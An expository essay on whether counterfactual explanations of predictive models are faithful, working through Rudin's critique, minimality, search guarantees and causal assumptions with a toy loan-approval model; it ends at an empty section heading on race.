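# Are counterfactual explanations faithful to the model they explain?

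## The charge against post-hoc explanations and the counterfactual alternative

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes how the input would have had to differ to change the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told, "With an income of £36,000 you would have got the loan." Banks, hospitals and courts use predictive models that nobody can follow step by step, and counterfactuals are one of several techniques for explaining such a model's decisions once it is in use. Critics of these techniques argue that the explanations they produce must misdescribe the model. Counterfactuals seem to be an exception, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered input and check whether the decision changes. How far they avoid the criticism depends on what a counterfactual means and how people interpret it.

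### Black boxes and surrogates

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a decision or a score. A learning algorithm picks the function by adjusting numerical weights until the outputs fit past examples. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or a trade secret. Even a small model can be complicated. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, built a small neural network to predict law students' grades from three features, and it had 941 weights.

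With a real black box there is nothing readable to check an explanation against, so a toy model is more use here. Take a lender whose model looks at income I and debt D, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the current job Y. The model approves a loan when

I − 2D + 3Y ≥ 30,

with one exception: it always refuses when I is above 40 and Y is below 3. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £6,000 and has been in the job for two years. The score is 30 − 12 + 6 = 24, and the model refuses. The inputs at which the decision switches make up the model's decision boundary. Here that is mostly the flat surface where the score equals 30, and the exception cuts a corner out of the approval side.

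A post-hoc explanation is made after training, for a model that was not built to be readable. It is often a surrogate, a second and usually simpler model that stands in for the first. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list decision trees, rules and linear models as generally accepted to be readable. A surrogate can be global, covering all possible inputs, or local, covering only inputs close to a single case. LIME, a widely used local method, makes altered copies of the case, runs the black box on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original.

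Suppose someone does this for the refused applicant, and none of the altered copies has an income above £40,000. They might well recover the rule "approve when I − 2D + 3Y is at least 30", which matches the model on all of those copies. But an applicant with I = 45, D = 6 and Y = 2 scores 39, so the surrogate approves someone the model refuses.

### Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility

Fidelity is how closely the outputs an explanation predicts match the outputs the model gives. Guidotti and colleagues treat it as a kind of accuracy, with the black box's outputs as the right answers. For local surrogates, the test uses inputs near the one being explained. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius and takes the root-mean-square gap between the surrogate's predicted probabilities and the model's. By this kind of measure, the loan surrogate matches the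 model perfectly close to the applicant and gets worse as the radius grows.

Faithfulness concerns how the model arrives at its outputs, but researchers define it differently, and an explanation can be faithful under one definition and not another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it to mean accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", and acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on what such a process is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the steps of the explanation to match the network's internal activations layer by layer. They use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement between outputs alone, which is the same as fidelity. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*,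 count a counterfactual as faithful if the altered input fits what the model has learned about cases in the target class.

Plausibility also has two meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean how convincing people find an explanation. In work on counterfactuals, it means how realistic the altered input is; Altmeyer and colleagues require the input to come from the true distribution of cases in the target class. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can be convincing without accurately describing the model. The system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although neither kind of highlight reflects how the model works.

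### Rudin's argument

Rudin's paper, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, is the best-known attack on post-hoc explanation. A good deal hangs on the definition she starts from. An explanation, as the field mostly uses the word, is "a separate model" meant to replicate most of what the black box does. Her argument then runs as follows:

1. An explanation is a second model, one that people can read.
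2. If it were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original.
3. In that case nobody would need the original, which would in effect have been readable all along.
4. A black box is not readable. So its explanation is not completely faithful, and for some inputs it may be wrong.
5. Users cannot tell which inputs those are. So they cannot trust the explanation, or the black box either.

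Given the definition, the first four steps hold up well. In the loan example, leaving out the exception makes the surrogate easier to read but wrong about some high earners. Jacovi and Goldberg reach much the same conclusion by a different argument. They reason that an interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and will deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They draw a milder lesson from this, that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree and by region of the input space. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it.

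The fifth step is weaker. Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so one cannot trust any of them. That follows only if the errors could be anywhere. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well because they know at what scales it fails. A surrogate could be useful in the same way if its users knew where it was accurate. They complain that researchers rarely establish these limits, and that a layperson who receives the surrogate without them may be misled.

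The errors can be large. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) trained rule-based models on three credit datasets and used the explanations as predictors. A false positive was a case that matched an explanation for an adverse decision although the model had not made that decision. LIME's false positive rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. Zhong and colleagues had to convert LIME's output to a rule-like format for the comparison, which may have hurt its performance.

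The same paper loosens step 2. Zhong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it contains every condition of one rule that produced the decision, even if it omits the model's other rules. If the model refuses someone under the rule "income below $5,000", that rule is a faithful explanation, although it shows nothing of the rest of the model. So an explanation that isn't meant to represent the whole model can be faithful without being equal to it. Step 2 doesn't apply to such explanations, and a critic needs a different argument against them.

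One of Rudin's two complaints about post-hoc explanations is that a surrogate can match the model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model described a trend in the scores, and she would rather people called such descriptions trends or summaries. Her complaint is good but hard to apply consistently. By Zhong and colleagues' definition, "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" is also a faithful explanation of the refusal above, even though the rule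 behind that refusal does not use age. They defend this on the grounds that splitting the rule in two by age would not change any decision.

Rudin's other complaint is that post-hoc explanations can be incomplete even when they are accurate. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Rudin shows one photograph with saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

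Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly concede that the explanations are inaccurate but argue that they are useful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI and saliency masks were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI alone. This result is a reason to use the masks, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful to the model.

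In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the omission complaint a mathematical form. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the decision alone reveals. They prove that several popular kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex, and become informative once something limits its complexity. This version of the charge can apply even to explanations that are true and are not separate models.

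### Counterfactuals as an alternative

Wachter and colleagues were writing about the EU's data protection law, and about what a person needs in order to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They argued that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned output p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In symbols, f(x) = p and f(x′) = p′, where x′ differs from x only in the named variables. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that x′ describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the outcome is different.

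The idea of counterfactual explanation comes from the theory of knowledge, and so does one of its limits. Suppose someone believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. It is true that the believer would not think so if the person had been born under another sign, but star signs have nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, a counterfactual can show that a loan model's decision depends on income without showing that income predicts repayment.

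Wachter and colleagues distinguish counterfactuals from what the field usually meant by "explanation", an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm. A counterfactual describes how the decision depends on external facts, and one can state that dependency without knowing the internal logic. For the loan model, the internal logic is the formula, the threshold of 30 and the exception. The dependency is that this applicant, with this debt and job history, was refused at an income of £30,000 and would have been approved at £36,000.

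Nor does finding a counterfactual require a surrogate. Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and search over inputs for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the original case. They raise λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the output is close enough to y′. At every step the search consults the model itself.

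Counterfactuals still count as post-hoc explanations, and Oh and Jin (2026) list them alongside LIME and saliency maps in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. But the first step of Rudin's argument applies only to an explanation that is "a separate model" meant to replicate the black box. A counterfactual is not such a model, and Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds.

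For the refused applicant, three single changes each bring the score to exactly 30, and none of them triggers the exception:

| Input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| I = 30, D = 6, Y = 2 (actual) | 30 − 12 + 6 = 24 | refusal |
| I = 36, D = 6, Y = 2 | 36 − 12 + 6 = 30 | approval |
| I = 30, D = 3, Y = 2 | 30 − 6 + 6 = 30 | approval |
| I = 30, D = 6, Y = 4 | 30 − 12 + 12 = 30 | approval |

Comparing each of the last three rows with the first supports the pointwise claim that the model refuses the actual input and approves the altered one. Running the model on both inputs is enough to check this. A lender who adds that the change is the smallest that would have worked is also making a minimality claim, which two runs cannot establish because it covers every smaller change too. The minimality claim also depends on a choice of distance, because nothing in the loan formula determines whether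 £6,000 more income is a bigger change than £3,000 less debt or two more years in the job.

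## Why a counterfactual can be exactly true, and what that truth covers

The pointwise claim about the £36,000 income covers only the outputs of two runs of the lender's model, so it involves no approximation.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also calls counterfactuals "always truthful" to the model because they use its actual predictions. Altmeyer and colleagues agree that a valid counterfactual has full local fidelity by construction, but they argue that fidelity is not enough.

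A counterfactual is true by construction only if someone ran the altered input through the model and that exact input is the one described to the applicant. If a language model wrote the counterfactual, nobody may have run it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) describes how the second condition can fail. Models often store a category such as occupation as a row of zeros and ones. A common shortcut lets the search for a counterfactual use fractions in that row and rounds them at the end. In the paper's experiments, the rounded input did not always get the target decision. Running the model again after rounding would catch the error.

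A counterfactual that is true of the data on file may also be wrong about the person, because the data can contain errors. Rudin points out that a COMPAS score needs more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms contain an error. Wachter and colleagues say counterfactuals can help people check their own data. An applicant who is told that a debt of £6,000 prevented approval, but who owes £3,000, knows what to dispute.

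### Whether Rudin's argument applies

Rudin argued that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model. This holds for an explanation that gives an output for every input, because a function that agrees with the model everywhere is the model. A counterfactual covers only two inputs. Many different models would refuse this applicant at £30,000 and approve them at £36,000, including one without the exception for high earners who are new in their jobs. So the counterfactual can be perfectly accurate without being the lender's model, and it can't be wrong about other inputs because it makes no predictions about them.

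The argument applies again if the lender keeps adding counterfactuals. A lender who published the decision for every possible input would have published the model as an enormous table, and nobody would need the original. Each true counterfactual added along the way would increase coverage without adding any error, but it would also make the explanation longer. A single counterfactual is brief and correct, but it leaves out nearly all of the input space, which a surrogate covers briefly but with mistakes.

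In an appendix, Rudin responds to the view that counterfactuals let a company give useful information while keeping its model secret. She describes a counterfactual as a change that is "sufficient (but not necessary)" for the prediction to switch. A lender might tell a rejected borrower that cutting debt by $5,000 and raising savings by 50% would have secured the loan, when a job paying $500 more a week would also have secured it. The borrower ought to hear about the easier option, but the lender doesn't know which one that is. It is hard to find out, and the answer may change once the borrower starts trying (the better-paid job may be harder to get than expected). Rudin therefore says it is unclear whether counterfactuals would suffice for high-stakes decisions.

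Even "sufficient" needs a qualification. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, point out that the change is sufficient only with the person's other features held fixed. They call counterfactuals partial, because most of the conditions for the outcome go unstated, and local, because those conditions differ between people. An income of £36,000 is enough for our applicant, but someone with the same job history and a debt of £8,000 would score 36 − 16 + 6 = 26 and get a refusal. (Methods with logical guarantees can find feature values that suffice whatever the other features are.)

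None of this makes the pointwise claim false. Rudin objects that a true counterfactual may be the wrong one to give, because the smallest change by the lender's measure may not be the easiest for the borrower. I think this is a good objection to relying on counterfactuals for advice, but it differs from her objection to surrogates, which is that they misdescribe the model.

### Three claims of different strength

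To say which change is smallest, the lender needs a way to compare pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of past cases from the middle value, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

A change then counts as small if it is small relative to how much people usually differ. Suppose the deviations among the lender's past applicants are 8 for income, 2 for debt and 3 for years in the job. The three changes that would each have secured the loan then cost:

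| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 36 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Debt from 6 to 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| Years from 2 to 4 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

So "with an income of £36,000 you would have got the loan" is still true, but "raising your income to £36,000 is the smallest change that would have worked" is false. A lender could make the false statement in good faith after running the model twice and getting the outputs it expected.

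Two more years in the job is the smallest change that works, even when combinations are included. One unit of change raises the score by 8 points if made to income, 4 if made to debt and 9 if made to years, so a combination that includes income or debt would require a larger total change. The exception can't make a smaller change sufficient, because it only turns approvals into refusals. This proves the minimality claim, but we can prove it only because we can read the formula.

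It also holds only for this distance. If the lender takes the square root of the summed squares of the same scaled changes, the nearest approval has an income of about £32,400, a debt of about £5,700 and three years in the job, at a distance of 0.47. Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in their network for law students' grades. For a student with a grade average of 3.1, an admission test score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction average. With the same network, a plain squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4, while the MAD-scaled distance gave a test score of 34 and no change in grades.

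A claim about overall logic is stronger still, because it concerns how the decision depends on income, debt and years across all inputs. Neither of the weaker claims settles it. The smallest change that would bring the applicant under the exception is to earn more than £40,000 with everything else unchanged. That is a distance of over 1.25 (10/8), well beyond the nearest approval at 0.67. If the lender deleted the exception from the model, the overall logic would change, but every pointwise and minimality claim made so far would remain as true or false as before.

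### The ball around the applicant

A nearest counterfactual carries information about more than two inputs. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) explain that if x′ is the closest input to x with a different decision, every input closer to x than x′ must get the same decision as x.

For our applicant, the radius is two thirds. An otherwise identical applicant with an income of £35,000 is inside the ball, at a distance of 0.625, and the model refuses them with a score of 29. If the lender wrongly presents the £36,000 income as the nearest counterfactual, the radius becomes 0.75. The larger ball contains the applicant with four years in the job, whom the model approves, so it is false that the model refuses everyone inside it.

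Dasgupta and colleagues use this reading to apply a general test of faithfulness to counterfactuals. They define faithfulness by two properties. Let f(x) be the decision on a case x, e(x) the explanation of that decision, and z another case drawn at random from the cases the model will be used on in practice.

- **Consistency** is the probability that z gets the same decision as x, given that both have the same explanation: Pr(f(z) = f(x) | e(z) = e(x)).
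- **Sufficiency** is the probability that z gets the same decision as x, given that x's explanation also applies to z: Pr(f(z) = f(x) | e(x) applies to z). It doesn't matter which explanation z itself received.

Their example is a classifier that labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency requires the same label for every photograph given that explanation. Sufficiency requires it for every photograph that contains a zebra, even one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree". Averaging either probability over all cases gives a score for the whole explanation system.

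A counterfactual is an input, so it isn't obvious which other cases it applies to. On the ball reading, it applies to the cases inside the ball, so a true nearest counterfactual has a sufficiency of 1. But a sufficiency of 1 doesn't prove that a counterfactual is the nearest, because sufficiency counts only cases that occur in practice. If no real applicant lies in the approved part of the lender's larger ball, the sufficiency is 1 even though the minimality claim is false. Unlike the pointwise claim, sufficiency can also change when the population of applicants does.

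Consistency is almost trivial when there are only two possible decisions. Two applicants with the same valid counterfactual x′ must have received the same decision, the one x′ did not receive. Yet Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the consistency of counterfactuals as 0.0 on each of three two-class datasets (heart disease, bank marketing and income), because every case had its own counterfactual. Their estimator compares cases that share an explanation, and it scores an explanation as zero if no other case in the sample has it.

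They prove that no better estimator could fix this in general. Take an infinite set of cases, half with each decision, and two explainers:

1. One gives every case a different explanation. No two cases ever share one, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1.
2. The other pairs each case with one that got the opposite decision, and gives both members of the pair the same explanation. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 0.5.

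With probability 1, an auditor who draws a finite sample will not draw both members of any pair. Every explanation in the sample will look unique under either explainer, so the auditor cannot tell the perfect explainer from the poor one.

This result rules out judging an unknown explainer from a sample of its explanations when none of them repeat. The proof also assumes that an explanation applies only to the cases that receive it. Under the ball reading, however, a counterfactual applies to other inputs inside the ball, so an auditor with access to the model can make up such inputs and run them. One approval refutes the minimality claim, though even a thousand refusals don't prove it. The result doesn't affect the pointwise claim, because checking that claim doesn't require a second case with the same explanation.

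Dasgupta and colleagues also tried making explanations coarser so that they would repeat. When they kept only the direction in which each feature moved, the share of unique explanations on the income dataset fell from 100% to 4%, and the estimated consistency rose to 0.91. But an explanation such as "higher income, less debt" can no longer be verified by running the model twice.

### Why a search finds a valid change more easily than the smallest one

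Most lenders would find a counterfactual by some form of the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which minimizes the distance from the applicant plus λ times the squared miss from the target. In the loan example, suppose the output is the score and the target is the threshold of 30. The search will change only the years, since they raise the score most per unit of distance. But it will stop 1/(18λ) points short of the target, because close to 30 the squared penalty is so small that another step would add more to the distance than it takes off the penalty. With λ = 1, the search ends at 3.98 years and a score of 29.94, so the applicant would still be refused. Raising λ to 100 shrinks the gap to less than a thousandth of a point but doesn't close it.

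The lender can easily fix this by aiming for 30.1, which with λ = 1 gives a score of 30.04, and then running the model on the result to confirm the approval. That one run shows whether the change is valid, however the search found it. In a test on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues aimed for a score of 0.5, and their printed counterfactuals score 0.51. They report that score, so their statements are true as worded, but a clinic with a strict cut-off at 0.5 would need to search a little further.

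A single run of the search cannot establish that the change it finds is the smallest. Wachter and colleagues use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in whichever direction lowers the objective fastest. It can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its immediate neighbours but worse than some point elsewhere. They therefore start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result, which makes finding the smallest change more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the lender's model had another quirk and approved anyone with a debt between £5,000 and £5,500. The nearest counterfactual would then be a £500 cut in debt, at a distance of 0.25. The slope of the score doesn't lead towards it, so every run of the search could miss it.

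In *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) work out how many runs a guarantee takes when one can only feed inputs to the model and see its decisions. They measure distance by the number of features changed. The obvious method is to try every single change, then every pair, and so on. With 100 yes-or-no features, this takes 100 single changes and 4,950 pairs to rule out changes to one or two features, and checking triples adds another 161,700.

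They found a much faster method for monotone models, in which raising a feature never reverses an approval (after flipping features like debt, where less is better). It needs about

S^O(Δ) · log d

runs, where d is the number of features, Δ is the number that the nearest counterfactual changes, and S, the sensitivity, is the largest number of features that could each flip the decision on their own at any one input. The method treats the model as if it were a decision tree and works out only the branches it needs. If a single change is enough, it must be to a feature on the path that the case takes through the tree, so the method can ignore all the others.

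Blanc and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in general. Any search that creates each new input by changing one feature of an earlier one may need on the order of d runs, even when a single change is enough to alter the model's output. The fast method doesn't apply to the loan model, because the model's exception makes it non-monotone. An applicant with two years in the job can lose the loan by earning more.

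A weaker kind of minimality is easy to check. Blanc and colleagues call a counterfactual minimal if no part of the change would have worked alone, and optimal if no other successful change involves fewer features. Raising our applicant's income to £33,000 and the time in the job to three years gives a score of exactly 30, while either change alone gives 27. The combination is therefore minimal, and two extra runs of the model confirm it. It isn't optimal, because two more years in the job alone would have been enough. That single change also has a smaller scaled distance, 0.67 against 0.71. A lender who says that "nothing less would have been enough" could mean that the change is minimal or that it is optimal.

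### Exact solutions

Someone who can see inside a model can sometimes prove that no closer counterfactual exists. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests into final groups called leaves, each with one decision. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada find the closest point in each leaf that has the desired decision, then take the closest of those points. In a tree that tests one feature at a time, each leaf is a box, so finding its closest point is simple. Features already within the box's limits stay the same, and the others move to the nearer limit. Trees that test weighted sums of features need a standard optimisation routine for each leaf. For both kinds of tree, the search averaged under a second per case on all six datasets.

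Their experiments also show that a published minimality claim can be wrong. In 2017, Tolomei and colleagues claimed that their method, Feature Tweaking, was optimal for a single tree. On a breast cancer dataset, every counterfactual it produced was true, in that the change led to the target decision. But the changes averaged 0.36 in size, against 0.13 for the exact method, so they were often not the smallest possible.

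Neural networks are harder. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, studied networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula. They give each unit an on-off variable and pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, software for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. One version of their method looks for a counterfactual within a very small distance of the applicant. If the solver proves that there is none, the method doubles the distance and tries again until it finds one, then runs a finer search for the nearest. Each failed search proves that the model's decision is the same everywhere within the distance searched. Claiming that a counterfactual is the nearest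 one requires this kind of proof, which gradient descent cannot supply.

They tested the method on networks with two layers of ten units, using 500 cases from datasets on income, reoffending and credit. It found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, a gradient-based tool, and found them faster. On the income data, DiCE returned no counterfactual for two of the 500 people.

Minimality is harder to prove for larger networks. Checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as the number of units grows. An earlier exact method could run without ever finishing on a network of 20 units. The mixed-integer version handles larger networks, but its running time still grows faster than DiCE's. In larger networks, rounding errors sometimes caused the solver to return no answer, or a counterfactual that was further away than it should have been, so Mohammadi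 and colleagues suggest running two versions of their method and comparing the results. Users of a large network may therefore have to take the minimality claim partly on trust, even from an "exact" solver, though they can still check the pointwise claim by running the network twice. Minimality is easiest to prove for small decision trees, which people can often read without any explanation.

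## What a single counterfactual leaves out

A model with ten yes-or-no features has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. It can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2^1024 possible models. A true claim that a particular change to an input would flip the decision fixes the output for only two inputs, the original and the altered one. 2^1022 possible models fit that claim, a number with 308 digits.

Claiming that a counterfactual is the nearest one fixes more of the model's outputs than the counterfactual alone does. Suppose the model takes ten binary features, distance is the number of features changed, and the nearest counterfactual changes two. The model must then refuse the actual input and all ten inputs that differ from it in one feature, and approve the counterfactual. Those twelve outputs are consistent with 2^1012 models, which can differ on the other 44 inputs that change two features.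 If the nearest counterfactual were five changes away, the claim would fix 387 outputs, so it reveals more about the model when the nearest counterfactual is farther away.

This count includes models that no lender would train. Günther and colleagues proved that counterfactuals become informative once something limits the model's complexity, and monotonicity is one such limit. Suppose the recipient knows that changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. An applicant with five yeses is refused, but two particular extra yeses would have secured approval. The model must then also refuse anyone whose yeses are all among the applicant's five, and approve anyone who has all seven, whatever their other answers. The pointwise claim now fixes 40 outputs instead of two, and the minimality claim fixes 200 instead of twelve. Most of the extra information comes from knowing that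 the model is monotone, and a lender's applicants rarely know such things about the model.

### Overshooting and falling short

Suppose a rival lender uses the same formula as the lender in the loan example, but without the exception for people who earn more than £40,000 and have spent less than three years in the job.

| Input | Lender with the exception | Rival without it |
|---|---|---|
| I = 30, D = 6, Y = 2 (actual) | refusal | refusal |
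| I = 36, D = 6, Y = 2 | approval | approval |
| I = 30, D = 3, Y = 2 | approval | approval |
| I = 30, D = 6, Y = 4 | approval | approval |
| I = 41, D = 6, Y = 2 | refusal | approval |

Both lenders can truthfully give the applicant any of the three counterfactuals. An applicant who hears that £36,000 would have been enough will probably assume that £41,000 would be too. That is correct at the rival, but an applicant who reapplies to the first lender with £41,000 will be refused again.

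Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list monotonicity among the things people assume when they expect counterfactuals to be useful. Without it, applicants who overshoot the suggested value, or get only part of the way there, can end up worse off than before. For instance, a model might learn that people with two to four years in their job are good borrowers but people with five or more are not.

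Applicants who make only some of the changes in a counterfactual usually apply again and get a new explanation. In *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhou (2023) proves that no progress is wasted if the lender always gives the exact nearest counterfactual, using a distance that adds up the changes feature by feature. Under those conditions, the nearest counterfactual stays the same at every point along the way.

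Approximate searches offer no such guarantee. In Zhou's example, a mortgage model approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 of debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 of debt. A gradient search gives an applicant with $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt the second profile as a target, and gives an applicant with $30,000 in savings and $3,000 of debt the first. If either applicant moves halfway to the target each time, they will alternate between these two starting positions forever, even though every explanation they receive is true.

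Zhou also simulated partial effort with models trained on income and credit data. On the income data, partial effort increased the total work needed to get approved by as much as 80% in some settings. On the credit data, it reduced the total work for two of the three search methods, probably because their counterfactuals lay well inside the approval region and people could stop early.

### Everything else unchanged

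Wachter and colleagues' definition requires all the other variables to stay the same. That is easy to arrange when running the model, since anyone can enter a higher income and leave the rest of the form alone. It is harder for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment, and the loan model shows how large the effect can be:

- If the applicant moves to a new job that pays £36,000, Y falls to zero and the score is 36 − 12 + 0 = 24, the same as before. In fact, no starting salary would be enough with a debt of £6,000. The score doesn't reach 30 until the salary reaches £42,000, and by then the exception applies.
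- If the applicant stays for another year and gets a raise to £33,000, the score is 33 − 12 + 9 = 30, and the model approves the loan. The raise is half of what the counterfactual suggested.

An applicant who hears only about income may not know that the lender also considers job history, and so has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

Wachter and colleagues knew they were treating features as independent. They argued that this is reasonable when people use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, because errors in different entries can be treated as unrelated. They also thought it would be extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to a lay audience. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check a file, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to change jobs.

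Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, shows that one refusal can have two different income counterfactuals, depending on whether other features stay fixed or change with income. In the example, a lender approves a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 is refused. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income just above 100,000. If savings rise with income, an income just above 85,000 is enough.

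The lower figure is more realistic, but it would no longer be enough if an applicant heard it and decided to spend some savings. Beckers therefore wants explanations to specify which features must keep their current values and which ones the applicant must not interfere with. Here, the initial deposit must stay at 2,500, and the applicant must let the savings grow as usual. Beckers proves that the different readings of a counterfactual coincide if no feature affects any other, so a method that assumes independence can't distinguish them.

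### What counted against the applicant

US credit law has long required lenders to explain refusals by giving reasons rather than counterfactuals. The official interpretation of Regulation B, published by the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal but doesn't specify how many. A typical reason is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Barocas and colleagues point out that such reasons are vaguer than counterfactuals and often omit the size or even the direction of the change needed.

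They also use a different point of comparison. One method in the official guidance compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people in the loan example average £34,000 in income, £8,000 in debt and four years in the job.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 34 | −4 |
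| Debt | −12 | −16 | +4 |
| Years in the job | 6 | 12 | −6 |

The principal reasons would be time in the job, then income. But the lender could truthfully tell the applicant only that they would have got the loan with a debt of £3,000, even though debt is the only factor on which they do better than people who just passed. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as closer to a justification of the decision and counterfactuals as closer to practical advice. An applicant who gets only a counterfactual may never learn which factors counted against them.

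A stricter account would list feature values that guarantee the refusal whatever the other values are. Some researchers call a minimal list of this kind an abductive explanation. They call a minimal set of features whose change could reverse the decision a contrastive explanation. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reviews work on the duality between the two. In the loan model, changing income alone can reverse the refusal, so any list that guarantees the refusal must include income. The same is true of debt and years in the job, so the list must include all three values in the application. Each of the three counterfactuals mentions only one of them.

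Guarantees are hard to get for a large model, so some researchers measure necessity and sufficiency by degree. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) discusses a probabilistic version, in which the sufficiency of x for y is P(y|x) and its necessity is P(x|y). *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) measures both by searching for counterfactuals, and uses the results to test feature attributions, which score each feature by its contribution to the output. LIME gets these scores from its local linear model, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

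For 200 cases from each of three datasets, they took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest and tested each in two ways:

- **Necessity:** they let the search change only that feature, and measured how often it found a counterfactual.
- **Sufficiency:** they let the search change everything except that feature, and measured how much less often it succeeded than when it could change everything. (Dasgupta and colleagues use the same word for a property of whole explanations.)

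On German credit data with 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many of the values were below 30%. Their sufficiency was close to zero, because the search almost always found a counterfactual without changing them. The other 17 features together had a necessity of nearly 100%, but comparing 17 features with one is uneven.

LendingClub, a loan company, gives each borrower a grade, and this grade dominated the model trained on its data. Changing only the feature that LIME ranked highest was almost always enough to produce a counterfactual. Even with one feature this dominant, the top feature's sufficiency was under 20% when the search used DiCE.

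Mothilal and colleagues ranked features by how often counterfactuals changed them. In 98% of the German credit cases, DiCE's top two features were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. To see how the methods can disagree, suppose a model approves an applicant when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, and the applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1. LIME and SHAP score x₁ higher because its weight is larger. But the total is only 0.55, so lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 reverses the decision. A counterfactual identifies a feature that could have changed the outcome, but that feature may matter little to the model overall.

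The choice of explanation method can also affect whether a model looks fair. Mothilal and colleagues studied a network that used 222 features to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. LIME gave the most weight to patients' medical complaints, which made the model look fair. The counterfactuals showed that changing a patient's demographic details could also change the prediction.

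### Dependence on race

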